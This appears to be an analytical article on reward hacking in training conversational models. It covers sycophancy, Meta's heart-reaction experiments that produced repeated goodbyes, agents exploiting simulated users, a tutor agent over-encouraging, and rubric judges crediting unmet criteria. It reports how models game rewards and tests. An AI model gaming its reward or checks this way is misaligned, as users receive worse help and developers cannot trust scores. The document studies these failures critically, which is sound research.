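The company announced that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if the A/B results were good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also planned to base training more on long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities. Those last two changes may not reduce sycophancy much. In the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic assistant kept its higher ratings for three weeks, and most people chose it.

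*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, December 2025) reports on a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive asked for better use of user signals. According to a passage quoted in ziyunli's notes on the article, the company had trained GPT‑4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. People involved in the training said that early versions trained heavily on these signals were not appreciably better on internal tests of science and reasoning. The signals therefore seem to have made the model more popular without making it more capable, though this comes from unnamed insiders.

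### Training on hearts

Meta published a much more complete experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on "love" reactions, the hearts users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so they trained a reward model on a million replies, 10% of them with hearts, to predict the chance of a reply getting one.

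They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and only the weight on hearts varied. Each version answered at least a million messages from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
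| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. It appeared in people's actual reactions as well as in the reward model's scores. Unlike in the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, the reward model predicted hearts well enough, but hearts were a poor measure of how well the replies served people.

The most visible shortcut was saying goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. The policy could therefore earn reward by producing the kind of reply that tends to come at the end of a good conversation, without making the conversation any better. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as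 many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The reward model's scores show why questions disappeared. In one example, a user said their day was going badly. One reply offered sympathy and asked what was on their mind. A second offered the same sympathy but replaced the question with encouragement and an introduction to a list of resources. The reward model scored the second reply higher, though the user might well have preferred to talk.

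The reward model also had less visible faults. It was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals because people rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

Han and colleagues found that users' heart reactions generally correlated positively with helpfulness, but that rewarding hearts more strongly lowered helpfulness. Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations.

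A reward for engagement, such as time spent, could produce the opposite shortcut to a reward for hearts, with the model prolonging conversations instead of closing them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian* cites a report that engagement metrics were taking precedence in the final stages of OpenAI's training, and says ChatGPT now often ends a reply with several suggestions for what to ask next. The report doesn't establish that the metrics caused the suggestions.

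### When has user feedback helped?

The argument for user feedback is that developers can't list everything people want from a conversation. A written rubric covers only what its writers thought of, and paid experts may not share users' priorities. Han and colleagues make this argument for Meta's approach, and their results give it some support. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a good reply is hard to specify. But *Who's in Charge?* found the most potential for distortion in relationships, so feedback is especially risky to trust in an area where it adds the most information.

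Hearts have some connection to lasting satisfaction. In Meta's data, new users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the chatbot's replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using it in the second week. The figure was 5% for thumbs-up ratings. These are correlations, and people who already like chatbots may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

User feedback worked best as a small part of the reward, alongside other rewards. With a weight of 0.1, Meta's model gained hearts but became slightly less helpful. The researchers saw none of the repeated goodbyes, although "bye" was already almost three times as common as before. They found this weight by training several versions and reading their replies, since choosing by hearts alone would have favoured the version that kept saying goodbye. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the reply is also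 helpful, but did not test this.

User feedback can be safer for testing a model than for training it. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted score on a fixed set of messages correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. Han and colleagues propose using this score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. However, none of the ten versions had been trained directly to get hearts, so the score may be less informative about a model that has learned what gets them.

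Negative reactions may be the most useful kind. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was among the signals it was monitoring when it discovered the problem with GPT‑4o in the two days after release. But users can only complain about faults they notice. The simulated customers who believed their tickets were booked would have had no reason to complain until they tried to travel.

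## Does a model trained with simulated users serve real ones?

Training with simulated users can make a model serve real ones better, but often the model improves only with simulated users. Most simulated users are easier to deal with than people, and a policy can overfit to one simulator so much that it gets worse with others. In the most direct test so far, people saw no improvement in an assistant trained with a model role-playing the user, and a modest improvement in one trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages.

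### Why developers simulate users

Training requires many conversations, roughly 38,000 for the tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained. Hiring real students for that many would be expensive, take months, and expose them to a half-trained tutor. GRPO also compares several attempts at the same problem, and a simulated student, unlike a real one, can start it eight times with no memory of the earlier attempts.

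Simulated users are usually general-purpose assistant models prompted to play the user. Unlike many real users, these models tend to be helpful, clear and polite, because developers trained them to be.

A policy trained with simulated users may learn tricks that work only on the simulator, such as a phrasing that makes the simulator volunteer a hint. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that if a simulator agrees with the policy's errors, the policy can win approval without doing the task.

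An agent may also fail real users without using a shortcut, because simulated users gave it too little practice at something real users need. Suppose simulated customers give their order number in the first message 95% of the time, and real customers 40% of the time (both numbers are invented). An agent that never asks for the number can still help 95% of simulated customers but only 40% of real ones. Asking would raise the reward in only one training conversation in 20, so training does little to reinforce it.

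### How simulated customers differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people. The Carnegie Mellon researchers used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves airline and retail customers by looking up and changing database records. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers paid 451 people to play the customer instead, with the same 165 tasks and the same agent, GPT‑5.2. They collected three human conversations per task and compared them with conversations from 31 simulators.

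Their realism index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four of these cover behaviour. The other two measure how closely the agent's success rate and the customer's ratings match those from the human conversations. The behaviour scores compare how often something happens. If *M* is the simulator's rate and *H* the human rate, the score is

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

Equal rates give 100. GPT‑4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives 48.

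The index was 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared groups of people with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek‑V3.1, scored 76.0. Better assistants weren't reliably better simulators. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0, below the small GPT‑4o-mini at 72.1.

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT‑4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
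| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The four behavioural differences concern style, information, uncertainty and reactions to errors. Simulators were wordy and uniformly polite, and they gave too much information at once. A simulated customer tends to open with a full name, email address, order number and date, where a person might just ask for help with a return.

As a simulated user, GPT‑4o sounded unsure even when its instructions were clear, while some other simulators sounded too certain. When a conversation went badly, people complained and blamed the agent, whereas simulators politely tried something else. The evidence on reactions to errors is the weakest because the researchers counted words and phrases in all messages, not just those that followed an agent's mistake.

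All this makes the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap for a newer agent, GPT‑5.5, which succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with three leading simulators. The paper's figure for people is also 63.6%, so it may come from the earlier conversations with GPT‑5.2. If so, the gap is wider partly because GPT‑5.5 is a better agent.

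Simulators also rate generously. GPT‑5.1 rated how human the agent seemed higher than the participants did by 55% of the scale, and its overall quality higher by 18%. It was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task. GRPO has little to learn from if nearly every conversation gets a high rating.

The benchmark's reward, which checks whether the final database is exactly as expected, didn't match people's judgments either. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. They thought it had failed, or only partly succeeded, in 33% of those that passed. It isn't clear which judgment was right. Later audits found faults in some of the tasks and checks, but a customer can't see the database and may wrongly believe that a change went through.

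Telling a simulator to be more realistic doesn't easily fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT‑5-mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *AutoSim* (2026) describes the same difficulty with simulated users of a search assistant, who averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Several kinds of prompt changed the averages, but a classifier could still tell simulated users from real ones, with an AUC that never fell below 0.85 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

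The participants in the Carnegie Mellon study were also playing a role. Someone paid to pretend to return a pair of shoes has little reason to get angry, so real customers may differ from simulators even more than the participants did.

### A sound reward and a predictable user

A policy can exploit a simulated user even when the reward is hard to game. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained service agents with a reward based on the state of a database, so an agent couldn't earn it just by sounding convincing. But the agent had to learn from the simulated customer what to change. It could therefore still raise its reward by using phrasing that got this simulator to reveal more than a person would.

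To test for this, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter agent twice, with DeepSeek‑V3.2 simulating the customer both times. The runs differed only in the simulator's *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 0.1, the simulator nearly always picks the most likely word, and at 1.0 its replies vary much more.

The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward in training, and earned it sooner. Its test results stayed high when DeepSeek‑V3.2 played the customer. When GPT‑4.1 played the customer, its results rose and then fell, with a sharp drop on retail tasks after a peak at around step 600 to 700 of training. The agent trained with the more random customer earned less reward in training, but its results with GPT‑4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

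The agent's results with GPT‑4.1 fell after being better a few hundred steps earlier. A lack of practice with other customers would explain a plateau better than this decline. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to exploit its simulator, but they infer this from the curves. The experiment also doesn't measure what would have happened with people, because GPT‑4.1 is another language model.

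The main LOGIGEN result should be read with the same caution. The best LOGIGEN agent succeeded in 79.5% of tasks on τ²‑Bench, a successor to τ-bench, with DeepSeek‑V3.2 playing the customer. The same model had played the customer in training, although at the safer temperature of 1.0. Many of the other agents in the comparison were tested with GPT‑4.1 as the customer.

### Changing only the simulator

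Suh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the experiment most relevant to real users. They trained several copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same judges, scoring criteria and training method, changing only the simulated user. All the simulators in the main comparison came from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

Three were role-playing simulators, which were told how to act as a user. The fourth, the *fitted* simulator, was trained further to predict what a user would write next, using the users' side of about 270,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT's underlying models.

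The researchers first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply. Judges not used in training checked each reply against a list of requirements for that conversation, and the assistant that met more of them won.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 51.1% |
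| Role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play, real opening message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play, real opening message and varied personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fitted to real users' messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The personas were short instructions, for example to be impatient and expect quick answers. Both the personas and the real opening messages helped, but the fitted simulator still produced the best assistant. Its advantage over plain role-play was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing. The advantage was not significant in mathematics and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user.

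Using a larger model helped when the simulator was fitted, but not when it role-played. With role-play and personas, moving to a newer model with 32 billion parameters raised the win rate only from 61.3% to 63.3%, which could be chance. With fitted simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the win rates were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a person, whereas a larger fitted model captures more of how people write.

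WildBench favours the fitted simulator somewhat, because the benchmark's conversations come from the same source as the simulator's training data. The human study doesn't have this problem. Its 283 participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two unnamed assistants, whose replies appeared side by side. They chose the better reply at each turn, for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from that reply.

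| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fitted simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fitted simulator, against trained with role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's reward, but people had no overall preference between that assistant and the untrained one. They preferred the assistant trained with the fitted simulator, though they still chose the untrained one about four times in ten. Participants often described the preferred assistant's writing as personal and attentive to context, but some found it too long. They liked the complete drafts from the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator, but often said its writing was stiff and used too many bullet points.

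Suh and colleagues blame the role-play assistant's failure on the mismatch between simulated and real users. A role-playing model reacts to each reply in a similar, orderly way, so the assistant never practises with someone who rephrases a request confusingly or changes direction. By this account, the assistant lacked practice rather than learned a trick for raising the reward. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, because in both cases the reward goes up and real users don't benefit.

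The role-playing simulator in the human study invented the opening message, while the fitted simulator started from a real one, so the better result could come partly from the openings. The later messages seem to matter too, because on WildBench the assistant trained with the fitted simulator also won 60.0% of comparisons against the one trained with role-play and real openings.

The participants also reported only which reply they preferred at the time. As in the studies of user feedback, that doesn't quite measure which assistant helped them write the better piece.

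### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

Human studies are expensive, so developers need a cheaper warning sign. One is a *cross-simulator test*, in which the trained policy talks to a simulated user it didn't meet in training. This is how Zeng and colleagues noticed their agent's decline. Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulator, including a second fitted one based on later conversations that played no part in training. The scores here run from 0 to 100:

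| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-play | Trained with role-play and personas | Trained with fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fitted | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The three trained assistants look almost equally good with the role-playing user and differ clearly only with the fitted users. Scores can't be compared across rows, because fitted users are harder for every assistant, but the ranking within each row is informative. In a related comparison, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator widened its lead as conversations with that simulator went on, while its lead with a role-playing user stayed about the same.

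The cross-simulator test got the ranking right but overstated the benefit. With the second fitted simulator, the assistant trained with role-play scored 12 points more than the untrained one, yet people had no preference between the two. The writing tasks in the human study may explain some of this difference. But the same judges scored the test and supplied the training reward, so some of the 12 points may reflect their biases, which changing the simulated user does not correct.

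The result also depends on which unfamiliar simulators are used. If Suh and colleagues had used only role-playing simulators, the test would have shown little difference between the assistants.

### Simulated students

A simulated student has to sound believable and make believable mistakes. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, using about 2,000 online conversations between human tutors and middle-school students working on math problems. At each point, they had a model write the student's next message and compared it with what the student had written.

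One of the simulated students was GPT‑4.1 with a prompt adapted from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' prompt. Its message was the same kind as the real student's, such as an answer to a question, 50% of the time, compared with 68% for the best model trained on real students' messages. But when a student had made an error, the prompted model made the same error only 2% of the time, and the trained models 8% at best. The trained models were also no better than the prompted one at predicting whether the student would be right or wrong. Training had taught them to write more like students, but not much about what a particular student doesn't understand.

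This matters for a tutor's reward, which depends on what the student gets wrong and what helps. (The student in the Zurich experiment had one advantage over GPT‑4.1 here. It was a small model that really couldn't solve most of the problems, so it didn't have to pretend.)

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated students on real learners' records, then used one to train a chess tutor. They wanted a simulated student to make the moves the real player would make and to improve after good advice. In chess, their simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT‑5.4 playing the student. After advice about a mistake, the simulators switched to the better move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT‑5.4.

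The 91% does not necessarily show that the simulator is realistic. For chess, a language model wrote the advice after the fact, and the score measures whether the simulator reaches the correct move, not whether the real player would have, so a simulated student that always followed the advice would score 100%.

In the tutoring experiment, the tutor sees a chess position and a real player's bad move and writes advice. The simulated student then chooses a new move, and the tutor's reward is how much better that move is, as calculated by a chess program. Yang and colleagues compared a tutor without this training, one trained with GPT‑5.4 as the student, and one trained with their own simulator. Eight competitive chess players gave 74 sets of ratings without knowing which tutor was which.

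| Tutor | Advice without a misleading factual error | Quality of guidance (1 to 5) | Fit to the student (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT‑5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim reward | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with StudentSim did best on all three measures, but the simulated student may not explain all of its lead. Its reward also had two parts that the GPT‑5.4 reward lacked. One penalized advice that misdescribed the board, and the other penalized advice that didn't follow the intended teaching style. The first and last columns measure similar things. The lead over the tutor trained with GPT‑5.4 was only 0.23 points on the quality of guidance, where the overlap is less direct.

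Training with GPT‑5.4 as the student may not have made the tutor less accurate either. The scores of 75.7% and 71.6% correspond to 56 and 53 of 74 ratings, a difference of three. The reward could explain the tutor's lower score for fit, though Yang and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. The raters had in mind a student who prefers to be led by questions. But when the reward depends only on better moves, the tutor can earn it by naming the best move, just as a mathematics tutor could earn the reward for correct answers by giving the answer.

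The experiment is a proof of concept, as they say themselves. The raters judged the advice, and no students learned chess from it.

### Are simulators fitted to human text better or worse?

The results of the Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley studies seem to conflict. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, UserLM‑8B, a simulator fitted to real users' messages from WildChat, scored 62.0 on their realism index, 14 points below the best prompted model. But Suh and colleagues fitted a simulator to WildChat in much the same way, and training with it produced the better assistant.

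The tasks explain much of the difference. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions about flights, orders and what to accept if the first request fails. WildChat users mostly bring their own requests to a general assistant, so their messages give a model little training in following long instructions. UserLM‑8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent instead of playing the customer. It also put almost twice as many details, such as order numbers, into each message as people did. Agents succeeded less often with the fitted simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble with complicated instructions, not to their being realistically difficult customers. Suh and colleagues expect that their own simulator would struggle on τ-bench for the same reason.

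The realism index also measures something different: how closely a simulator's behaviour and ratings match those of people on set tasks, whereas the Berkeley study measured how good an assistant is after training with the simulator. A simulator that forgets half its instructions is a poor stand-in for a particular customer, but its short, vague or unexpected messages may still be good practice for an assistant that helps people write. The two fitted simulators were also different models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and size affected the Berkeley results.

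In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of simulator on the same 2,000 tasks. Prompted models generally conveyed what the user wanted but didn't sound like users. Even the best, GPT‑5.6 Sol, passed the test for naturalness in only 10.2% of conversations. Most fitted simulators sounded more natural but left out parts of the task. The researchers called a conversation valid if it covered at least 80% of the user's requirements, ended properly, avoided basic faults such as repetition, and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. The Berkeley simulator did best among the earlier simulators, but only 14.1% of its conversations were valid. Even so, people had preferred an assistant trained with it.

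So the two findings are compatible. Fitting a simulator to human text seems to help when the assistant's job resembles the conversations in that text, but it isn't enough when the user has complicated instructions to follow. Neither study trained customer-service agents with each kind of simulator and then tested them on people, which would settle the question for customer service.

Newer simulators are trained with reinforcement learning to combine the two strengths, and this training is itself subject to reward hacking. Gul and colleagues rewarded their simulator for covering the task and for fooling a detector of simulated messages. With a fixed detector, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness score within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. They therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps. The final simulator produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time.

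Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had a judge score the simulator's message against the real user's from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning that the simulator's seemed much more likely to be the human one. In early trials the simulator learned to write messages that the judge found more human than the real ones, so the researchers stopped giving extra reward for scores above 5. When they later asked people to pick out the real user's chat message, people chose the simulator's 57% of the time.

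Phan and colleagues trained their simulator on human conversations and on users' own reports of what they were thinking. They also trained it to show 13 awkward behaviours, such as keeping a requirement secret or refusing to clarify. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT‑5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulators. This cross-simulator test was much broader than the Berkeley one. However, the Berkeley assistant trained with role-play also improved with unfamiliar simulators, and people didn't prefer it.

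## Can the reward be rewritten so that the shortcut stops paying?

A developer can often rewrite a reward so that a known shortcut scores lower than honestly helping the user, but the new reward usually allows another shortcut. Adding a term to a weighted sum is the easiest change and the least reliable, because a policy can offset a loss on one term with gains on the others. In some experiments, removing the faulty term or requiring the policy to meet several criteria at once has worked better.

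### Four ways to change a reward

For a tutor that has learned to give answers away, the developer has four options:

| Change | For the leaking tutor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add a term to the sum | Subtract a penalty when the tutor leaks | Enough correct answers can outweigh the penalty |
| Remove the faulty term | Stop rewarding correct answers | The remaining reward may not favour teaching |
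| Make a criterion a condition | Give no credit for correct answers after a leak | A near miss earns as little as a complete failure |
| Restrict the actions | Block replies that contain the answer | A filter has to recognise every leak |

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried the penalty in their λ sweep and the condition in their hard variant. In one run, they also removed the reward for correct answers, and the resulting tutor rarely leaked answers but gave little help.

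### The tutor that encouraged too much

Olukola and Rahimi compared adding a term to the reward, removing one and restricting the agent's actions in SmartTutor, a simulated Python course. The agent is a small neural network, not a language model. At each step it chooses one of eight teaching actions, such as giving a hint, explaining something in detail or setting an exercise. Simple rules then update the simulated student's engagement and mastery. Each version of the agent taught 30 sessions of 150 steps, with struggling, average and advanced students.

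One of the eight actions is encouragement. It can raise engagement by 0.8, more than any other action, but it never raises mastery.

| Version | Steps spent on encouragement | Severity index | Index without the demand criterion (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement reward | 25.8% | 0.645 | 0.611 |
| Mixed reward | 32.6% | 0.317 | 0.324 |
| Mastery reward | 1.9% | 0.105 | 0.093 |
| Mixed reward, restricted actions | 12.2% | 0.102 | 0.124 |

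The mixed reward gives a weight of 0.5 to mastery, 0.3 to engagement and 0.2 to whether the action suits the student. Even so, the agent chose encouragement in almost a third of its steps.

Mastery has the largest weight, but the weights apply to quantities on different scales. The simulation multiplies changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100 before weighting them. Encouragement therefore adds 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the reward through engagement, while a typical mastery gain of about 0.01 adds 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. Olukola and Rahimi give the contribution of encouragement as only 0.24 because they leave out the factor of 3.

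This comparison is rough, since teaching actions can raise engagement too. But the students' total gains average only 0.002 to 0.004 per step, so a typical step may contribute much less than 0.5 through mastery. Olukola and Rahimi tested only one set of weights, and a different set might have led to quite different behavior. By the same arithmetic, an engagement weight of 0.2 would have brought encouragement down to 0.48.

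The arithmetic also doesn't explain why the agent encouraged students more under the mixed reward than under engagement alone, where mastery didn't count. The difference could be chance, because it amounts to about two sessions' worth of steps out of 30, and in a related version of the system the agent sometimes repeated a single action for nearly a whole session.

### Did the restrictions make the difference?

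In the restricted version, the agent could teach only concepts whose prerequisites the student had mastered. A filter was also supposed to keep the average *cognitive demand* of the agent's actions at 0.4 or above over any ten steps. Cognitive demand is rated from 0 for encouragement to 1 for a challenge.

Olukola and Rahimi measured the result with an index of how severely each agent hacked its reward:

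index = (agent's total reward / highest total reward of any agent) × √((*p*² + *d*² + *e*²) / 3).

Here *p* is the share of ten-step windows with too little progress, *d* is the share with too little cognitive demand, and *e* is the share of steps at which accumulated engagement exceeded accumulated mastery by more than a set margin. For the restricted agent, *p*, *d* and *e* were 0.214, 0.058 and 0.345, so the square root is 0.237. Its reward was 43.3% of the highest, which gives an index of 0.102.

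They conclude that reward design alone may not be enough and that tutoring systems need constraints. The comparison with the mastery reward weakens that conclusion, because dropping engagement from the reward brought the index down to 0.105, not significantly different from 0.102. Students also learned about the same amount from both agents.

The index also favours the restricted agent, because it counts low cognitive demand as a violation and only that agent had a filter against it. The last column of the table gives the index recalculated from the other two criteria. On that version, the agent trained on mastery does somewhat better than the restricted one.

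The reward ratio has another problem. The mastery agent's total reward was 47.5, almost exactly 100 times its students' total mastery gain, which suggests that the index counts each agent's reward in that agent's own units. If so, multiplying mastery by 200 instead of 100 would have doubled the mastery agent's index without changing its behavior.

In SmartTutor, Olukola and Rahimi defined encouragement as teaching nothing. They acknowledge that this is a worst case, since real encouragement can keep a struggling student going. The simulated students always stay for 150 steps, so none of them quit even if the agent almost never encourages them.

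Restrictions may still help a developer who has good reasons to keep engagement in the reward. With the filter off, the agent gave the same simple type of explanation in 137 of 150 steps in one session. But four challenges and six encouragements have an average demand of exactly 0.4, which the rule behind the filter allows, so an agent could still encourage the student in 60% of its steps.

### Written criteria as a reward

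A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for replies to a particular message. A judge decides which criteria a reply meets, and the reward is usually those criteria's share of the total weight. Developers use rubrics for medical questions and other tasks without a checkable answer. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model's single score because anyone can see which criteria the reply was judged to meet.

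In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Depending on the run, either a weak judge, GPT‑4o-mini, or a much stronger one, GPT‑OSS‑120B, applied the rubrics. A panel of three leading models from different companies, none of them used in training, regraded the replies.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the policy had just started getting credit for. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

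| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the policy had not met about two thirds of the criteria it was newly getting credit for, according to the panel. Both judges made three kinds of error about equally often. They accepted a reply that met only part of a criterion, credited something the reply implied but never stated, or accepted a reply that was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one.

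Even with a better judge, part of the problem remained because the rubrics were incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. Training had raised the replies' completeness by about one point on a seven-point scale, but lowered their conciseness by almost three points and their relevance and factual correctness by about one each.

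In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for things a reply should contain and only 8.6% was for mistakes or unwanted content. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a doctor can list the facts that a good answer about asthma should mention, but can hardly list every false or irrelevant statement that a policy might add. During training, the policy met more of the criteria for what to include (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those for what to avoid. The imbalance probably contributed to the decline in quality, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this by training on a more balanced rubric.

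### Criteria that have to hold together

Adding up the criteria creates another shortcut, because a reply can miss the most important one and make up the points on others. In an invented example, a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the rubric has six criteria of equal weight. Three are about urgency: the reply should ask the baby's age, name the signs that call for emergency care, and put this advice first. The other three are about care at home, such as giving fluids. The table compares the usual sum with a reward that gives half a point for each group only if the reply meets all three of its criteria.

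| Reply | Sum of criteria | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| All the home care, but the emergency signs come last | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| All the urgent advice, no home care | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All the home care, no urgent advice | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the reward is a sum, the reply that buries the emergency signs scores highest. Grouping removes that advantage but still gives the reply with no urgent advice the same reward as the one with all of it. The developer could also make the urgent group a condition for earning any reward.

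*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested grouped criteria on medical questions. It evaluated replies against a held-out set of physician-written criteria for whether a reply makes the right decision for the particular patient. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.1 on these criteria. After training on the usual weighted sum, it scored 26.0, even though it met more of the ordinary rubric criteria. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question.

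With grouped criteria, the score was 36.8, and the reply about the baby was half as long and met both criteria. This reward also included *failure clauses*, which cancel a group's points if, for example, the reply delays urgent care. Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. Having the judge give one score for the whole list recovered nearly 40%, about as much as the full method, so the gain may come mainly from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. Cutting the replies by 42% did not change the physicians' score, so length was not the main cause.

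The grouped version still scored well below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. A language model applied all of these criteria, and no doctor judged the replies. In general dialogue and writing, however, two judges who saw no rubric preferred the models trained on the weighted sum to the untrained ones.

The same paper also tested the rewards without training a model. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward. Under the weighted sum, naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. From these figures, a developer could expect trouble before training began. Under the full grouped reward, naming an item raised the reward by 2.2 points and deleting the key advice lowered it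 by 2.2.

Strict conditions make learning harder. If a policy meets each of three criteria 30% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all three in only 2.7% of its replies. About 80% of groups of eight replies would then contain no reply that meets all three, and GRPO would have no success to reinforce in those groups. This difficulty may have contributed to the hard variant's small gains in the tutoring experiment.

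### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubric's criteria unchanged but ignores a random share of them at each training step. All the replies in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This is meant to stop a stock format, such as a bulleted summary that always satisfies "well-organized", from earning points at every step.

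They trained 8-billion-parameter models with GPT‑4o-mini as the judge, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, regrade the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT‑4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
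|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell by 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and by 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were close together, so a developer who could use the stronger judge would gain far more by stopping training at the right moment than by using dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none. Yang and colleagues also tried a published method that gives extra weight to the criteria on which replies differ most, and it did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged (27.0 in medicine).

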